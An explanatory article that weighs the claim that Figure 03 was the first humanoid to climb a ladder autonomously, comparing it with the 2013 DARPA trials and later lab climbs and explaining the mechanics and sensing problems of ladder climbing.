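# Figure 03's August 2026 ladder climb compared with earlier humanoid ladder climbs

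## What did Figure show in August 2026, and who called it a first?

Figure 03 is a humanoid, a robot shaped roughly like a person, made by the American company Figure. Brett Adcock founded the company in 2022, according to Ackerman's *Figure Promises First General-Purpose Humanoid Robot* (2023). Investors committed more than $1 billion in a single funding round that valued the company at $39 billion, according to Intel Capital's *Figure Exceeds $1B in Series C Funding at $39B Post-Money Valuation* (2025).

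Figure unveiled its third humanoid, Figure 03, on 9 October 2025 for housework such as laundry and loading the dishwasher, according to Robophilosophy's *Launch of Figure 03*. The robot is 1.68 metres tall, weighs 60 kilograms and can carry 20 kilograms, The Decoder reported. It has a soft textile covering and a camera in each palm, so it can still see what it is gripping when its main cameras are blocked. An AI model named Helix controls it. By April 2026 Figure had built more than 350 of these robots and said it could build one an hour.

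On 1 August 2026 Adcock, Figure's chief executive, posted a video of a Figure 03 climbing a short ladder. Three days later, in the Geekweek Interia article *Przełom w robotyce. Robot humanoidalny wspina się po drabinie* ("Breakthrough in robotics. A humanoid robot climbs a ladder"), Dawid Długosz described the robot as the first humanoid to climb a ladder without human help.

Humanoids had attempted ladders before. In 2013 the US military's research agency, DARPA, included a ladder task in the trials of its Robotics Challenge, a competition for disaster-response robots. Laboratories have also sent humanoids up ladders using carefully computed movements. In June 2026 researchers reported that a Unitree G1, a smaller humanoid from China, had learned to climb in simulation and then climbed real ladders. Whether Figure 03 still came first in some sense depends on what the robot did and what people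 did in each case, and a short video is a poor guide to what people did.

### The clip and the post

Adcock wrote with the video, "F.03 can now climb a ladder, fully autonomous." The quote comes from *Figure 03 demonstrates autonomous ladder climbing in video*, the industry site Humanoid.guide's summary of an Interesting Engineering report.

The footage shows the robot gripping a short ladder and climbing it with no visible human help. TechRepublic's *Figure 03 Humanoid Robot Climbs Ladder Autonomously in New Demo* (2026) describes the climb as slow and controlled. A Figure press photo that Geekweek Interia ran with its story shows the robot, in black, standing in front of a metal structure that looks like an industrial ladder.

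The three outlets report little else about the physical set-up. None gives the length of the clip, the number of rungs or the ladder's inclination (its angle from the horizontal). A useful comparison of speed needs the seconds per rung, which is the climbing time divided by the number of rungs climbed, and this can't be calculated from the description "slow".

Some AI researchers responded to the clip with modest praise such as "good progress", according to Humanoid.guide. Adcock, who argues for legged robots in factories, warehouses, offices and homes, called wheeled robots "an utter dead end" in a separate post. A ladder is a useful example for his argument because an ordinary wheeled base cannot climb one. Humanoid.guide was not persuaded that the clip settles the question for industrial sites, where simpler mobile platforms may be enough.

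One video of one climb can show that the robot climbed a ladder once, but not how often it succeeds, what it does when a foot slips, or whether it could climb with a load. Adcock seems to accept the general point. In October 2026 he announced that a Figure 03 had walked on a treadmill for nine days, covering 348 miles in 1.2 million steps while attached to a power cable. Le Fil Robotique's *Un robot humanoïde parcourt 1,2 million de pas lors d'un test d'endurance* (2026) reports that he wanted to push the robot until it broke, to find faults that short demonstrations do not reveal. No comparable test on a ladder has appeared.

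### Where the word "first" came from

Długosz made the claim twice. The description attached to the Geekweek Interia article, which search engines and social networks typically display, calls Figure 03 the first humanoid to get past a ladder without a human's help. The article's opening makes a broader claim, that the robot did something "for the first time in the history of robotics". Długosz names no source for either statement.

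In the article, Długosz attributed a weaker claim to Figure itself, writing that the company boasts of another milestone in robotics, one that opens new possibilities for humanoids. Calling the climb a milestone doesn't rule out that others did it years earlier.

Adcock claimed even less. In saying "F.03 can now climb a ladder", he compared Figure 03 only with what the same robot could do before. Had Figure meant to claim a world first, it would probably have said so plainly, because it has readily made such claims before. In 2023 it introduced its first robot, Figure 01, as "the world's first commercially viable general purpose humanoid robot", although Ackerman pointed out that Figure 01 did not yet exist. In January 2026 it released a four-minute dishwasher demonstration in which a robot carried out 61 actions in a full-sized kitchen. Ngo (2026), in *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes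 longest fully autonomous task*, quotes the company calling it the "longest horizon, most complex task completed autonomously by a humanoid robot to date".

Jerry Pratt, Figure's chief technology officer in 2023, had led the team that took second place at the finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, whose trials had included a ladder climb. Someone at the company probably remembered that. This doesn't prove that Figure never claimed a first somewhere, and a brief post on X leaves most things out, but the claim can be traced back only as far as Długosz.

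The other reports, from TechRepublic and Humanoid.guide, did not use the word "first". TechRepublic's story, which is dated 10 August and originally ran in its sister publication eWeek, attributes the claim of autonomy to Figure throughout and calls the milestone "encouraging but not conclusive". It notes that the company has not published success rates or test conditions, or shown how the robot would cope with carrying equipment or with bad weather. Humanoid.guide adds that nobody independent has verified the demonstration. It wants to see repeated runs, ladders of different shapes and a full account of the conditions under which the robot was autonomous.

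Długosz's wording may explain how "can now" became "first in history". The text explains "fully autonomously" as "and so without any help from a human", which could easily lead someone to assume that earlier robots must have had help.

The careful reports also contain small additions of this kind. TechRepublic and Humanoid.guide both list ladders among the terrain that a recent Helix upgrade is supposed to handle, and both credit this to Figure. The company's April 2026 account of that upgrade lists stairs, ramps and uneven ground as the terrain. It mentions ladders only in the term "fallback ladders", a name for software that lets a robot with a minor fault keep working at reduced performance.

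### What "autonomous" can cover

In teleoperation, a person controls the robot's movements remotely in real time. The operator can sit in another room and watch through the robot's cameras, so a robot may be teleoperated even if no one else appears in the video. Humanoid.guide accurately describes the August climb as "without visible human assistance", but that description doesn't rule out teleoperation. Adcock was more specific about the film that launched Figure 03, saying that "nothing in this film is teleoperated", according to The Decoder. For the ladder climb, TechRepublic reports that Figure says the robot used neither remote control nor a scripted sequence, which would rule out teleoperation if true.

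Supervised autonomy is harder to spot. The robot plans or executes a movement itself, without a person steering its limbs, but it needs a person to approve, trigger or correct the movement to keep climbing. For example, an operator might click on a rung in the camera image, check the software's plan for moving a hand there, and then let the robot carry it out.

A team can describe such a climb as autonomous in good faith. Luo, Zhang and Hauser wrote in *DRC-Hubo* that their software enabled DRC-Hubo, a humanoid for the 2013 DARPA challenge, to "autonomously mount, climb, and dismount". According to the caption of one of their videos, human operators detected and corrected an error. The two statements are compatible because the software computed the movements, while people watched and stepped in when one went wrong. Either statement alone would have misled readers into calling DRC-Hubo fully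 autonomous or remote-controlled.

A climb is autonomous in the strict sense only if the robot chooses and executes every movement without a person's input after the command to start. The command itself doesn't count against autonomy, because somebody has to tell the robot which ladder to climb and when.

The ladder climbs of the past thirteen years fall into two broad groups, based on how the robot arrives at its movements.

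Planned-motion climbing computes the movements from a geometric and physical model of the robot and the ladder, which includes details such as the lengths and masses of the limbs, the strength of the joints and the positions of the rungs. A planning program uses the model to find a workable series of contacts, the places where a hand or foot bears on a rung or rail. It then finds joint movements that carry the robot from one set of contacts to the next without a fall or a collision. Luo and colleagues used this method, and ran their planners before the robot existed to determine what specifications a humanoid would need in order to climb. The method's weak point is its reliance on an accurate model, since a plan is of little use if a rung is not where the model places it.

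The newer family replaces the planner with a policy, a trained neural network that turns sensor readings into joint commands. Engineers set up a simulated robot, define a numerical reward and let the network learn to climb by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. For a ladder, they might reward height gained and penalise falls.

The simulation matters because a robot that learned by falling off real ladders would soon break. Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the procedure for walking. The company simulated thousands of copies of its previous robot, Figure 02, in parallel, each with slightly different physical parameters. The copies faced varied terrain, changes in how the motors respond, trips, slips and shoves, and a single network had to learn to control them all. This produced years of simulated experience in a few hours.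 Figure varied the copies because no simulator matches reality exactly, and a network that can control thousands of slightly inaccurate simulated robots has a fair chance of controlling the real one.

Running the policy on the physical robot with no further training is called zero-shot transfer. Four-legged robots climbed ladders using learned policies before two-legged robots did. In *Robust Ladder Climbing with a Quadrupedal Robot*, Vogel, Baines and colleagues (2024) combined a policy trained by reinforcement learning with hooked attachments for the robot's limbs.

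The terms "planned" and "learned" don't reliably distinguish old methods from new ones, or supervised climbs from autonomous ones. A planner can get a robot from the ground to the top without human intervention if it has a correct model of the ladder. A learned policy may only keep the robot balanced while a person with a joystick decides when it goes, where it goes and when it stops. "Zero-shot" describes training and doesn't indicate who was at the controls.

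### What the claim could mean

DRC-Hubo climbed a ladder about thirteen years before August 2026. However much its operators helped, that makes "first" false in its broadest sense, that no humanoid had climbed a ladder before.

Długosz's qualification, "without human help", most naturally means that earlier humanoids needed a remote operator and Figure 03 did not. This narrower claim is hard to judge because "help" could mean a person moving each limb, clicking on a rung, or catching one mistake in an otherwise unaided climb. A strict enough definition would exclude some of the earlier robots, but Figure 03 would have to meet it too, and Figure has not published the technical account that would show whether the August climb did.

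A third possible claim is that Figure 03 was the first humanoid to climb a ladder guided by its own cameras. Nobody in the coverage says this, but it best fits what was new at Figure in 2026. Until that year's upgrade, the part of Helix that controls the whole body relied on proprioception, the robot's sensing of its own joints, orientation and motion. It now receives camera images as well. This could matter a lot on a ladder, because a robot that cannot see must be told where the rungs are or feel for them. For this claim, 2013 matters less as a precedent, and the Unitree G1 of June 2026 is the one to check.

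The claim could be narrowed further, to the first climb by a humanoid from a production line, or by one over a certain weight. With enough qualifications, almost any climb is the first of its kind, but that then depends more on the qualifications than on what the robot did.

### Four questions to ask of any climb

Since the word "autonomous" stretches so far, it is better to ask about particular jobs and who did them. The same four questions apply to a robot from 2013 and to one from 2026:

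1. Who chose each movement?
2. Who located the rungs?
3. Did the team know the ladder, or alter it, beforehand?
4. Did anyone correct, hold or reset the robot?

A robot's movements can come from an operator, a planner, a policy or a script, which is a fixed sequence that engineers prepared earlier. Nobody touches the controls during a scripted run, but people still chose every movement in advance. A denial of remote control therefore doesn't rule out a script, so it is useful that Figure denied both.

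Figure 03 has the cameras to find a ladder's rungs for itself, but the company has given no details on whether it depended on them in August. People can also locate the rungs for a robot. An operator can mark them on a screen or, less visibly, an engineer can stand the robot at a measured distance from the ladder. From there, even a robot with no cameras could climb by repeating the movements that worked last time.

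Details about the ladder help distinguish a general climbing skill from a rehearsed performance. IEEE Spectrum's *Quadruped Robots Can Climb Ladders Now* describes a seven-kilogram, four-legged robot from Tokyo Metropolitan University with a kind of opposable thumb on each foot. It climbs vertical ladders without handrails "fully autonomously", and at the top it grasps the last rung with its hind legs and pushes itself onto the platform. The label is fair, since no one was steering, but the team had trained the system on that specific ladder, so we can't tell from this result what the robot would do on a ladder with different spacing. Grippier rungs or visual markers would also make a climb easier in ways that a viewer might never notice. Humanoid.guide raises this about the August clip, which does not show whether Figure had constrained the ladder or its surroundings for the test.

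The three ways people rescue a run are correcting the robot, holding it up and resetting it. The operators in the DRC-Hubo caption corrected an error from outside. A taut safety rope bears weight, while a slack one only catches a fall, so it matters which was used. Resetting is the easiest to miss, because a team can put the robot back at the foot of the ladder, try again and publish only the attempt that worked. IEEE Spectrum reported that the small robot in Tokyo took five tries. Figure has not said how many the August climb took.

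## Why is a ladder hard for a humanoid robot?

The number of attempts behind a video matters because a robot can fail at many points on a ladder and has few chances to recover. On stairs, the feet carry the load and the hands are free or rest on a handrail. Each tread has room for most of a foot, and a robot that misses a step can often catch itself with the other foot. A ladder has only narrow rungs, and on a steep one the hands have to keep the robot from falling backwards. Sun (2018) notes in *The Motion Generation of Stable Vertical Ladder Climbing Capable of Recognizing Rungs* that a robot may be able to recover from a fall while walking, but a fall from high on a ladder will probably leave it unable to work properly.

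Software that keeps a robot upright on a floor doesn't transfer well to ladders. It often relies on the zero moment point, roughly the spot on the ground where the floor's upward push balances the robot. The robot doesn't tip over while that spot stays within the area around its feet. Ellenberg (2014) writes in *A Stability-Estimator to Unify Humanoid Locomotion* that the simple models behind this method assume the centre of mass stays at a constant height and ignore the limits on how hard the hands can pull. Vaillant, Kheddar and colleagues (2016) report in *Multi-contact vertical ladder climbing with an HRP-2 humanoid* that they had to leave the Japanese research robot's built-in stabiliser, which was made for walking on flat floors, switched off.

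### One limb at a time

A climbing robot repeats a short cycle. It shifts its weight off one hand or foot, frees that limb, finds the next rung with it, puts weight on the new hold and raises its body. Moving one limb at a time keeps the other three on the ladder. *Ladder Safety* notes in its review of human climbing patterns that people sometimes move a hand and a foot almost together, which leaves two limbs in the air.

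Small risks add up over a climb. If each limb touches every rung of a ten-rung ladder, the robot makes forty contacts. If each contact had an independent 99% chance of success, the robot would complete all forty only about two-thirds of the time.

A robot can fail before any limb leaves the ladder. To lift a hand, it must first reach a pose that is stable both with and without that hand's support. HRP-2 has springy shock absorbers in its ankles, and when the controller didn't account for their flex, the robot fell sideways or backwards as soon as an arm started to move.

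Letting go with one limb can make the robot's body turn. While all four limbs hold on, small errors in their positions make them push and pull against one another through the ladder, and letting go releases that force. The moving limb can also snag. HRP-2 once caught its knee cover on a rung while moving its left leg from the ground to the ladder, and the strain made its motors cut out. Even if nothing is in the way, moving a limb too fast can unbalance the robot. On the vertical ladders in Ellenberg's simulations, the quick upward swing of the arms tipped the robot backwards.

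The free limb then has to clear any rungs in its way and reach the next one. An error of a few centimetres rarely matters when walking on a floor, but on a ladder it can make the limb miss the rung.

A missed or poor hold is most dangerous when the robot starts to rely on it. Ellenberg worked on the planning software for DRC-Hubo, which fell at the 2013 trials after a missed handhold that its remote operators could not see. He concluded that most failures began with a bad placement that went undetected while the robot was still. A motionless robot has time for a slow, careful check, but it needs a way to sense the hold. The Unitree G1 has no sensors in its feet, so *Fiatlux* (Bushuyeu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a simulated test in which a G1 climbs a stepladder to change a light bulb, estimates foot contact from the torques at the ankles.

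Raising the body changes the load on every hold, and one that seemed secure can slip. Measurements of people give some idea of the forces involved. In *Kinematics and kinetics of the shoe during unexpected ladder slip events*, the slipping foot pressed on the rung with about 59% of the person's weight on average, with a sideways force along the rung's surface of about 13%. The foot slid forward about 28 mm, reaching an average peak speed of 0.34 metres per second. A robot would have only a fraction of a second to respond to such a slip.

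### How hard the hands have to pull

A short calculation shows why a few degrees of inclination matter so much. The robot can be modelled as a rigid body at rest, with the rung under its feet as a pivot. Gravity acts at its centre of mass, which is a distance *s* up along the ladder from that rung and a distance *p* out from the ladder. The hands hold on at a distance *L* up along the ladder from the feet.

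On a ladder with inclination θ, the centre of mass hangs behind the foot rung by a horizontal distance of *p* sin θ − *s* cos θ. The first term comes from the body's distance from the ladder. The second is the amount by which the slope brings the body forward over its feet. Multiplying the horizontal distance by the robot's weight, *mg*, gives the turning effect that tips it backwards. The hands must cancel this with a pull *F* at right angles to the ladder, acting at distance *L*, so:

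*F* = *mg*(*p* sin θ − *s* cos θ) / *L*

The table gives the combined force at both hands for a robot of 60 kg, which is Figure 03's weight. The distances *p* = 0.35 m, *s* = 0.8 m and *L* = 1.2 m are illustrative, not Figure's measurements. A negative force means the hands push instead of pulling.

| Inclination | Force at the hands | A ladder at this angle |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | −48 N | the one that teams chose at the 2013 DARPA trials |
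| 65.5° | −7 N | one that the Unitree G1 climbed in 2026 |
| 70° | 27 N | the steeper ladder that DARPA offered |
| 80° | 101 N | |
| 90° | 172 N | HRP-2's |

The force changes direction at about 66°. Below that angle this robot could in principle balance on its feet alone, which supports the remark by Vaillant and colleagues that DARPA's 60° ladder was "more of a stairs than a ladder". On a vertical ladder the hands have to pull with a force equal to almost 30% of the robot's weight.

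The calculation assumes that the robot keeps the same posture at every angle, that its ankles exert no twisting force on the rung, and that nothing is accelerating. A real robot can lean in on a steep ladder if its knees have room. The calculation also covers only a side view, so it leaves out differences between left and right, which matter when one hand lets go.

On the vertical ladder, each hand pulls with 86 N while both hold on. When one lets go, the other must pull with all 172 N. The rung pushes the feet away from the ladder with an equal force. If the remaining hand is 15 cm to one side of the line of the force on the feet, the two forces twist the body around a vertical axis with a torque of about 26 newton-metres. The body swings like a door on a hinge unless the feet or the grip resist it. HRP-2 turned this way when it released its left hand, because its contacts lay almost in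 a straight line up the ladder and its grip was loose.

In Ellenberg's simulations, the robot generally completed fewer of its planned moves on steeper ladders. He tested Hubo+, an earlier robot from DRC-Hubo's family, with slimmer knees, more flexible legs and an artificially strong grip. His planner had found all seven moves needed to mount and start climbing each of ten ladders. Once the simulation included forces and friction, the robot completed seven moves on one 70° ladder and four on the other, four on each ladder at 75° and 80°, two on each at 85°, and none at 90°. Greater hand strength alone would not have solved this, because the simulated grip was already stronger than the real robot's.

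Other climbers also shift work to their hands. In simulations by Vogel and colleagues, a four-legged robot went from mostly pushing on the rungs to both pushing and pulling as the ladder got steeper. *The Effect of Climbing Ability and Slope Inclination on Vertical Foot Loading* cites an earlier comparison of people climbing a vertical wall and a wall overhanging by 10°. On the overhang, the vertical force was about 34% lower on the footholds and about 47% higher on the handholds.

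### Knees, reach and rails

A robot facing the ladder has to bend its knees towards the rungs. To make room, it holds its body further out, which increases *p* and therefore the pull on its hands. For the robot in the calculation, another 5 cm adds about 25 N on a vertical ladder. Climbing backwards moves the knees out of the way, and some robots at the 2013 trials did so.

Small changes to a robot's legs can make a large difference to whether a planner finds a way up a ladder. Ellenberg ran his planner on simulated ladders inclined between 70° and 90°, with rungs 20 to 35 cm apart. The planner found a complete seven-move sequence for the unmodified Hubo+ on 15% of them. Adding 10° of movement to the leg joints alone raised this to 43%, making the knees 1.5 cm slimmer alone raised it to 35%, and both changes together raised it to 70%. These plans are only geometrically possible, and the simulations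 with forces show how many of them can still fail.

US workplace rules require rungs to be level and evenly spaced, 10 to 14 inches (about 25 to 36 cm) apart, according to J. J. Keller's *Ladder requirements*. With wider spacing, a robot has to reach farther and lift its knees higher. *LadderMan* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the G1, which is only 1.3 metres tall, succeeded in simulation more than 95% of the time with rungs 24 to 28 cm apart and inclinations of 55° to 65°. Towards the edges of the tested range (20 to 30 cm and up to 70°), its average success rate fell to about 57%.

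The distance between the rails can matter as much as the distance between the rungs. *Vertical Ladder Climbing by the HRP-2 Humanoid Robot* (Vaillant, Kheddar and colleagues, 2014) describes HRP-2 climbing a ladder with rungs 30 cm apart and only 29 cm between the rails. The robot could not fit both feet on one rung, so to keep climbing it had to move a foot from the first rung to the third, a rise of 60 cm. When it reached for the seventh rung with its left hand, its left arm and left leg were fully extended and its right knee was touching the ladder.

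Rails can help a robot if its hands can grip them, because they offer a hold at any height. HRP-2's ladder had flat rails 6 mm thick, and one gripper could not hold on to a rail when the other let go. Simulations suggested that a firm grip on the rails would have made the climb easier and let the robot stay closer to the ladder.

### Strong hands and hot motors

A hand that can close around a rung may still be too weak to hold the robot there. For a vertical ladder, Ellenberg used a simpler version of the force calculation, assuming a 48 kg robot with its centre of mass 0.3 m out and its hands 1 m above its feet. The required pull was about 14.3 kilograms-force (140 N), and DRC-Hubo's hand was rated for at most 15 kilograms-force. One hand could hold the robot still, but with almost no strength to spare for movement or a poor grip.

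Such hands could not be expected to stop a fall either. According to *Ladder Use Ability, Behavior and Exposure by Age and Gender*, producing an upper-body force greater than one's own weight is critical to stopping a fall from a ladder. Each of DRC-Hubo's hands was rated for about 30% of the robot's weight, or about 60% for both together.

The shape of the hand matters too. HRP-2's gripper left a gap around the rung, and the robot's pull tended to force the fingers open because it acted where they were weakest. A hook can hold without squeezing. In simulations by Vogel and colleagues, hooked feet mainly helped a four-legged robot cope with sensor errors and sudden shoves. With these disturbances, the robot succeeded 96% of the time with hooked feet and 81% with ordinary ball-shaped ones. Without the disturbances, it succeeded more than 99% of the time with either type.

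Lifting a 60 kg robot by 30 cm takes only about 177 joules, or roughly 60 watts over three seconds. Holding still can be harder on the motors, because many robot joints need a continuous electric current to support a load, and that current produces heat. A slow climb therefore gives the robot more time to check each hold, but it also heats the motors for longer. HRP-2 could not monitor the heat of its motors, so its team used an infrared camera and found that the wrist and ankle motors were working hardest.

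### Finding a thin rung

Many walking robots turn their sensor readings into an elevation map, which stores the height of the ground at each point as seen from above. Stairs show up well on such a map, but Vogel and colleagues point out that a vertical ladder appears as a single line because its rungs lie directly above one another. They instead used an external motion-capture system to give their robot the ladder's position.

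A depth camera, which measures the distance to whatever appears at each pixel, can view the ladder from the front, but a rung takes up very little of the image. Zhao and colleagues' policy receives depth images of 60 by 80 pixels. If the 60 rows cover about 60° from top to bottom, a rung 17 mm thick, like those on HRP-2's ladder, fills only one row at a distance of a metre. A few missing pixels can therefore remove part of a rung, whereas they would leave only a small hole in the image of a floor.

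Many depth cameras also work by matching points between two images taken side by side. A plain horizontal bar looks nearly the same along its length, so it has few distinct points to match.

Play in the G1's camera mounting adds another error, this time in the camera's direction. Zhao and colleagues allowed for direction errors of up to 1.5° during training. An error of 1.5° shifts the apparent position of a rung one metre away by about 26 mm, more than the thickness of the rungs on HRP-2's ladder.

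Poor depth images made real ladders harder for the G1 to climb. It completed 22 of 30 climbs when another AI model cleaned up the images, but only 5 of 30 with the camera's raw depth readings.

### What a report of a climb needs to include

Comparing two climbs requires knowing the angle of each ladder, because the angle determines whether the hands steady the robot or hold it on the ladder. Rung spacing matters relative to the robot's size, so a 30 cm gap is harder for a short robot than for a tall one.

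The rungs' shape and thickness affect grip, footing and visibility. *Foot-body coupling angle is a strong kinematic predictor of friction requirements* used three designs typical of commercial ladders, from a round rung 22 mm across to a flat one 50 mm wide. One of the G1's ladders had rungs 20 cm wide, which makes them more like steps. The report should also say whether the ladder had rails, how far apart they were, and whether the robot held them. At the DARPA trials, teams could have the handrails removed.

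The robot must repeat the cycle more times on a taller ladder. If each contact succeeded 99% of the time, a three-rung climb with twelve contacts would succeed about 89% of the time, and a ten-rung climb about 67%.

The difficulty also depends on where the climb starts and ends. A robot skips mounting if it begins with its hands and feet already on the ladder, and it skips the dismount, the move from the ladder to a platform, if it stops below the top. Climbing down is a separate skill, and Bushuyeu and colleagues score it separately. The robot has to place its feet on rungs below its body, where its legs may block the camera's view.

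## What happened on the ladder at the 2013 DARPA trials?

DARPA created its Robotics Challenge in response to the Fukushima nuclear accident of March 2011. Lethal radiation kept people from reaching a valve that could have vented hydrogen, which later exploded. DARPA's *DRC Trials 2013 Countdown* (2013) suggests that sufficiently advanced robots might have averted the disaster. The agency announced the contest in April 2012 and held a round in simulation in June 2013. On 20 and 21 December 2013, sixteen teams brought physical robots to a motor speedway in Homestead, Florida, for the trials. The eight tasks included driving a utility vehicle, clearing debris, closing valves and climbing an industrial ladder. The results helped DARPA choose which teams to fund for the finals in 2015.

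DARPA did not expect much from the robots. Gill Pratt, who ran the programme, compared their walking and grasping to a one-year-old child's and said their brainpower was much farther behind.

### The ladder and the scoring

The ladder was 8 feet (2.4 metres) high, according to Live Science's *DARPA Robotics Challenge*, and had nine rungs, according to Luo and colleagues. All the teams chose the 60° inclination over the steeper one. The rungs were 10 cm deep, more like narrow treads than bars. If the ninth rung was at the full height, the rungs were about 27 cm apart vertically, roughly one and a half times the rise of an ordinary stair.

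Robots did not have to climb down. DARPA officials would lower them to the ground if necessary.

Each team had one scheduled attempt in front of an audience, with 30 minutes for the task, so it could not choose its best run to show, as a company can with a video.

Teams earned points based on how many steps their robots climbed, according to Vision Systems Design's *Google's Schaft humanoid robot wins DARPA Robotics Challenge* (2013). Each of the eight tasks had three parts worth a point each, according to Hackaday, so a robot could score without reaching the top. A team earned a fourth point if its robot finished the whole task without human intervention, making the maximum score 32 points across all tasks.

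The phrase "no human intervention", like Długosz's "without human help", is easy to misread. In the trials, an intervention meant people physically handling or resetting the robot on the course. Remote control did not count, so a robot could earn the bonus while an operator directed every movement.

The scores confirm this reading. A team needed the bonus to get four points on a task. SCHAFT, a Japanese company whose robot won the trials, got four points on six of the eight tasks, and IHMC Robotics, a Florida institute's team, did so on four, even though people operated both teams' robots remotely. DARPA's rule changes for the finals also fit this reading, because they barred people from physically intervening when a robot fell or got stuck. The bonus is therefore good evidence that nobody had to rescue a robot by hand, but no evidence that the robot was autonomous.

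The robots could also use power cords and wired communications, and they wore safety belays, ropes that kept them from hitting the ground if they fell. Popular Science's *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust* reports that most runs took at least half the time allowed and were possible only because of the power cords.

### What the operators did

DARPA distinguished teleoperation, in which a person dictates when and where to place each limb, from what it called "supervised" or "task-level" autonomy. With task-level autonomy, a person could say "Open the door" and the robot would find the handle, work out how hard to push and move its limbs by itself. DARPA wanted to encourage task-level autonomy, so it put the operators out of sight of the course, gave them only the robot's sensor readings, and deliberately worsened the connection part of the time.

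Pratt reported in Communications of the ACM's *Robots Compete in Disaster Scenarios* that the connection carried 100 kilobits per second with a delay of 500 milliseconds during the bad periods. At that rate, a single compressed photograph of 30 kilobytes takes 2.4 seconds to send. Video at ten frames a second would leave 1.25 kilobytes for each frame, too little to show clearly whether a hand has closed around a rung.

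Because of the delay, an operator's correction would reach a tipping robot at least half a second, plus the operator's reaction time, after it began to tip. That is too slow to catch a slipping foot, so even a heavily teleoperated robot had to keep its own balance while the operator decided where it should go and what it should do next.

Teams divided the remaining work differently. At MIT, an operator looked through the robot's cameras and used a touchscreen and stylus to point out an object such as a valve. The robot's software then matched the object to a template and planned the movement. Picking up a drill still took separate commands to locate it, walk to the table and grab it. Seth Teller, who helped lead MIT's team, said SCHAFT had "a very skilled puppeteering operator" who made good use of the robot's precise motions. Puppeteering here means real-time teleoperation.

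The online encyclopedia article *DARPA Robotics Challenge* says that people teleoperated the robots for the vast majority of tasks at the trials. That seems broadly right, although "teleoperated" doesn't distinguish between dragging a robot's hand towards a valve and telling the robot which valve to turn.

### Who scored on the ladder

DARPA (2013) named SCHAFT, which earned all four points, the best team on the ladder based on points and speed. Team KAIST, from the Korean university that developed DRC-Hubo, also reached the top of the ladder. Another team, led by Drexel University, also entered a DRC-Hubo, and Luo and colleagues ranked that team third on the ladder.

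| Team | Ladder points | Total points, all tasks | Result on the ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCHAFT | 4 | 27 | Reached the top |
| Team KAIST | 3 or 4 | 8 | Reached the top |
| DRC-Hubo (Drexel-led team) | 3 at most | 3 | Climbed eight of nine rungs, then fell |
| IHMC Robotics | 0 | 20 | No points |
| Chiron, NASA's Valkyrie team and Mojavaton | 0 each | 0 each | No points |
| Nine other teams | | 3 to 18 | None reached the top |

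At least four of the sixteen teams scored nothing on the ladder, including three that scored nothing on any task. KAIST's score is given as a range because a complete climb earned three points, plus a fourth if no one intervened. DRC-Hubo's upper limit is its team's total score for the whole event.

The ladder was hard even for a strong team. IHMC came second overall but scored zero on it. Its robot was an Atlas, a humanoid that Boston Dynamics built and DARPA supplied to several teams. IHMC was Jerry Pratt's team, and he later became Figure's chief technology officer.

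Each team had a single attempt, so the table doesn't give a success rate for any robot. Not all the competitors were humanoids in the ordinary sense. Carnegie Mellon University's CHIMP and RoboSimian, from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), both had four-limbed designs. JPL's Brett Kennedy told Communications of the ACM that he thought RoboSimian was by far the least humanoid of the entries.

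### SCHAFT climbed with its feet

SCHAFT's robot climbed the ladder without using its arms. It went up backwards, so that its knees bent away from the rungs, and it brought both feet onto each rung before stepping to the next.

This avoided much of what makes a ladder difficult, because at 60° the robot didn't need its hands to hold itself to the ladder. It could also steady itself with both feet on a rung before the next step. Climbing nine rungs took about eighteen foot placements and no handholds, half the contacts a robot would need if it also placed both hands at every level.

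SCHAFT's ladder also had its rails removed, according to Luo and colleagues, whose robot was competing against SCHAFT's. They called the ladder "specially modified" and said Hubo was the only robot able to climb with the handrails in place. The rules allowed teams to remove the handrails. Removing them makes the climb easier for a robot that doesn't use its hands, because it doesn't need the rails and has more room for its arms and body without them.

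SCHAFT's robot was unusually strong. Gill Pratt attributed this strength to its water-cooled electric motors, which could produce a lot of torque without overheating, an advantage in a slow climb. The company's founders, Junichi Urata and Yuto Nakanishi, came from a University of Tokyo laboratory with long experience of humanoids. Teller also pointed out that SCHAFT had had 20 months with its robot, while MIT had had four with its Atlas.

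It is harder to say how much of the climb the robot controlled. Teller, a rival, made his remark about puppeteering mostly about work with the hands, and he mentioned that a camera in the palm of the robot's free hand gave the operator a close view. Stepping between evenly spaced rungs is more repetitive, so the operator may have left more of it to software. Still, Communications of the ACM describes the robot as relying on real-time teleoperation, and the ladder score is consistent with that.

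SCHAFT's run therefore shows that a humanoid climbed a complete ladder in public in 2013, on its only scheduled attempt and without anyone handling it, but not that it climbed autonomously.

### One strategy, two Hubos

The two DRC-Hubo climbs were closer to what most people would picture, because the robots used their hands and the ladder still had its rails. The robots also climbed backwards.

The Drexel-led team went first. Its robot climbed eight of the nine rungs and then missed a handhold. The operators could not see the miss and told the robot to continue, and it fell. Team KAIST used the same strategy the next day and completed the ladder. Luo and colleagues date the fall to 21 December and KAIST's climb to 22 December, but the trials ended on the 21st, so the climbs probably took place on the 20th and 21st.

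Two robots of the same design, following the same strategy, therefore had one success and one fall, and climbed seventeen of eighteen rungs between them. The count of successes is more useful to anybody who wants a robot to reach the top, because a robot that falls from the eighth rung has not nearly completed the job. With only two runs, neither count is much of a guide to what would have happened over twenty.

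KAIST and the Korean company Rainbow developed DRC-Hubo from earlier robots in the Hubo series. It stood 1.2 metres tall without its head and had longer arms and legs than its predecessor, with roughly twice the maximum joint torque. Each arm had seven joints. The extra joints gave the planning software more than one way to put a hand in a given place, which helps when a rail or the robot's own body blocks the obvious route.

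### How DRC-Hubo planned a climb

Ellenberg credits colleagues at Purdue University and Indiana University, including Luo and Hauser, with much of the work on ladder climbing and motion planning. *Robust ladder-climbing with a humanoid robot* (Luo, Zhang, Hauser and colleagues, 2014) describes the method, whose main parts are a planner that computes the climb and a controller that helps the robot cope when the climb differs from the plan.

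The planner uses a model of the ladder to generate a sequence of moves and a trajectory that specifies how every joint moves over time.

Each posture along the way has to pass three kinds of check:

- **Contact:** the hands and feet that are supporting the robot have to stay where they are, with forces that the holds can actually supply.
- **Collision:** no part of the robot can pass through the ladder or through another part of the robot.
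- **Torque:** no joint can need more turning force than its motor can produce.

The planned motion is quasi-static, which means that it is slow enough for the planner to treat the robot as if it were standing still at every moment. Gravity and the forces at the contacts then have to balance. In the standard form of this calculation, with *f*ᵢ for the force at contact *i*, *r*ᵢ for that contact's position, *c* for the position of the centre of mass, *m* for the robot's mass and *g* for the downward acceleration of gravity as a vector:

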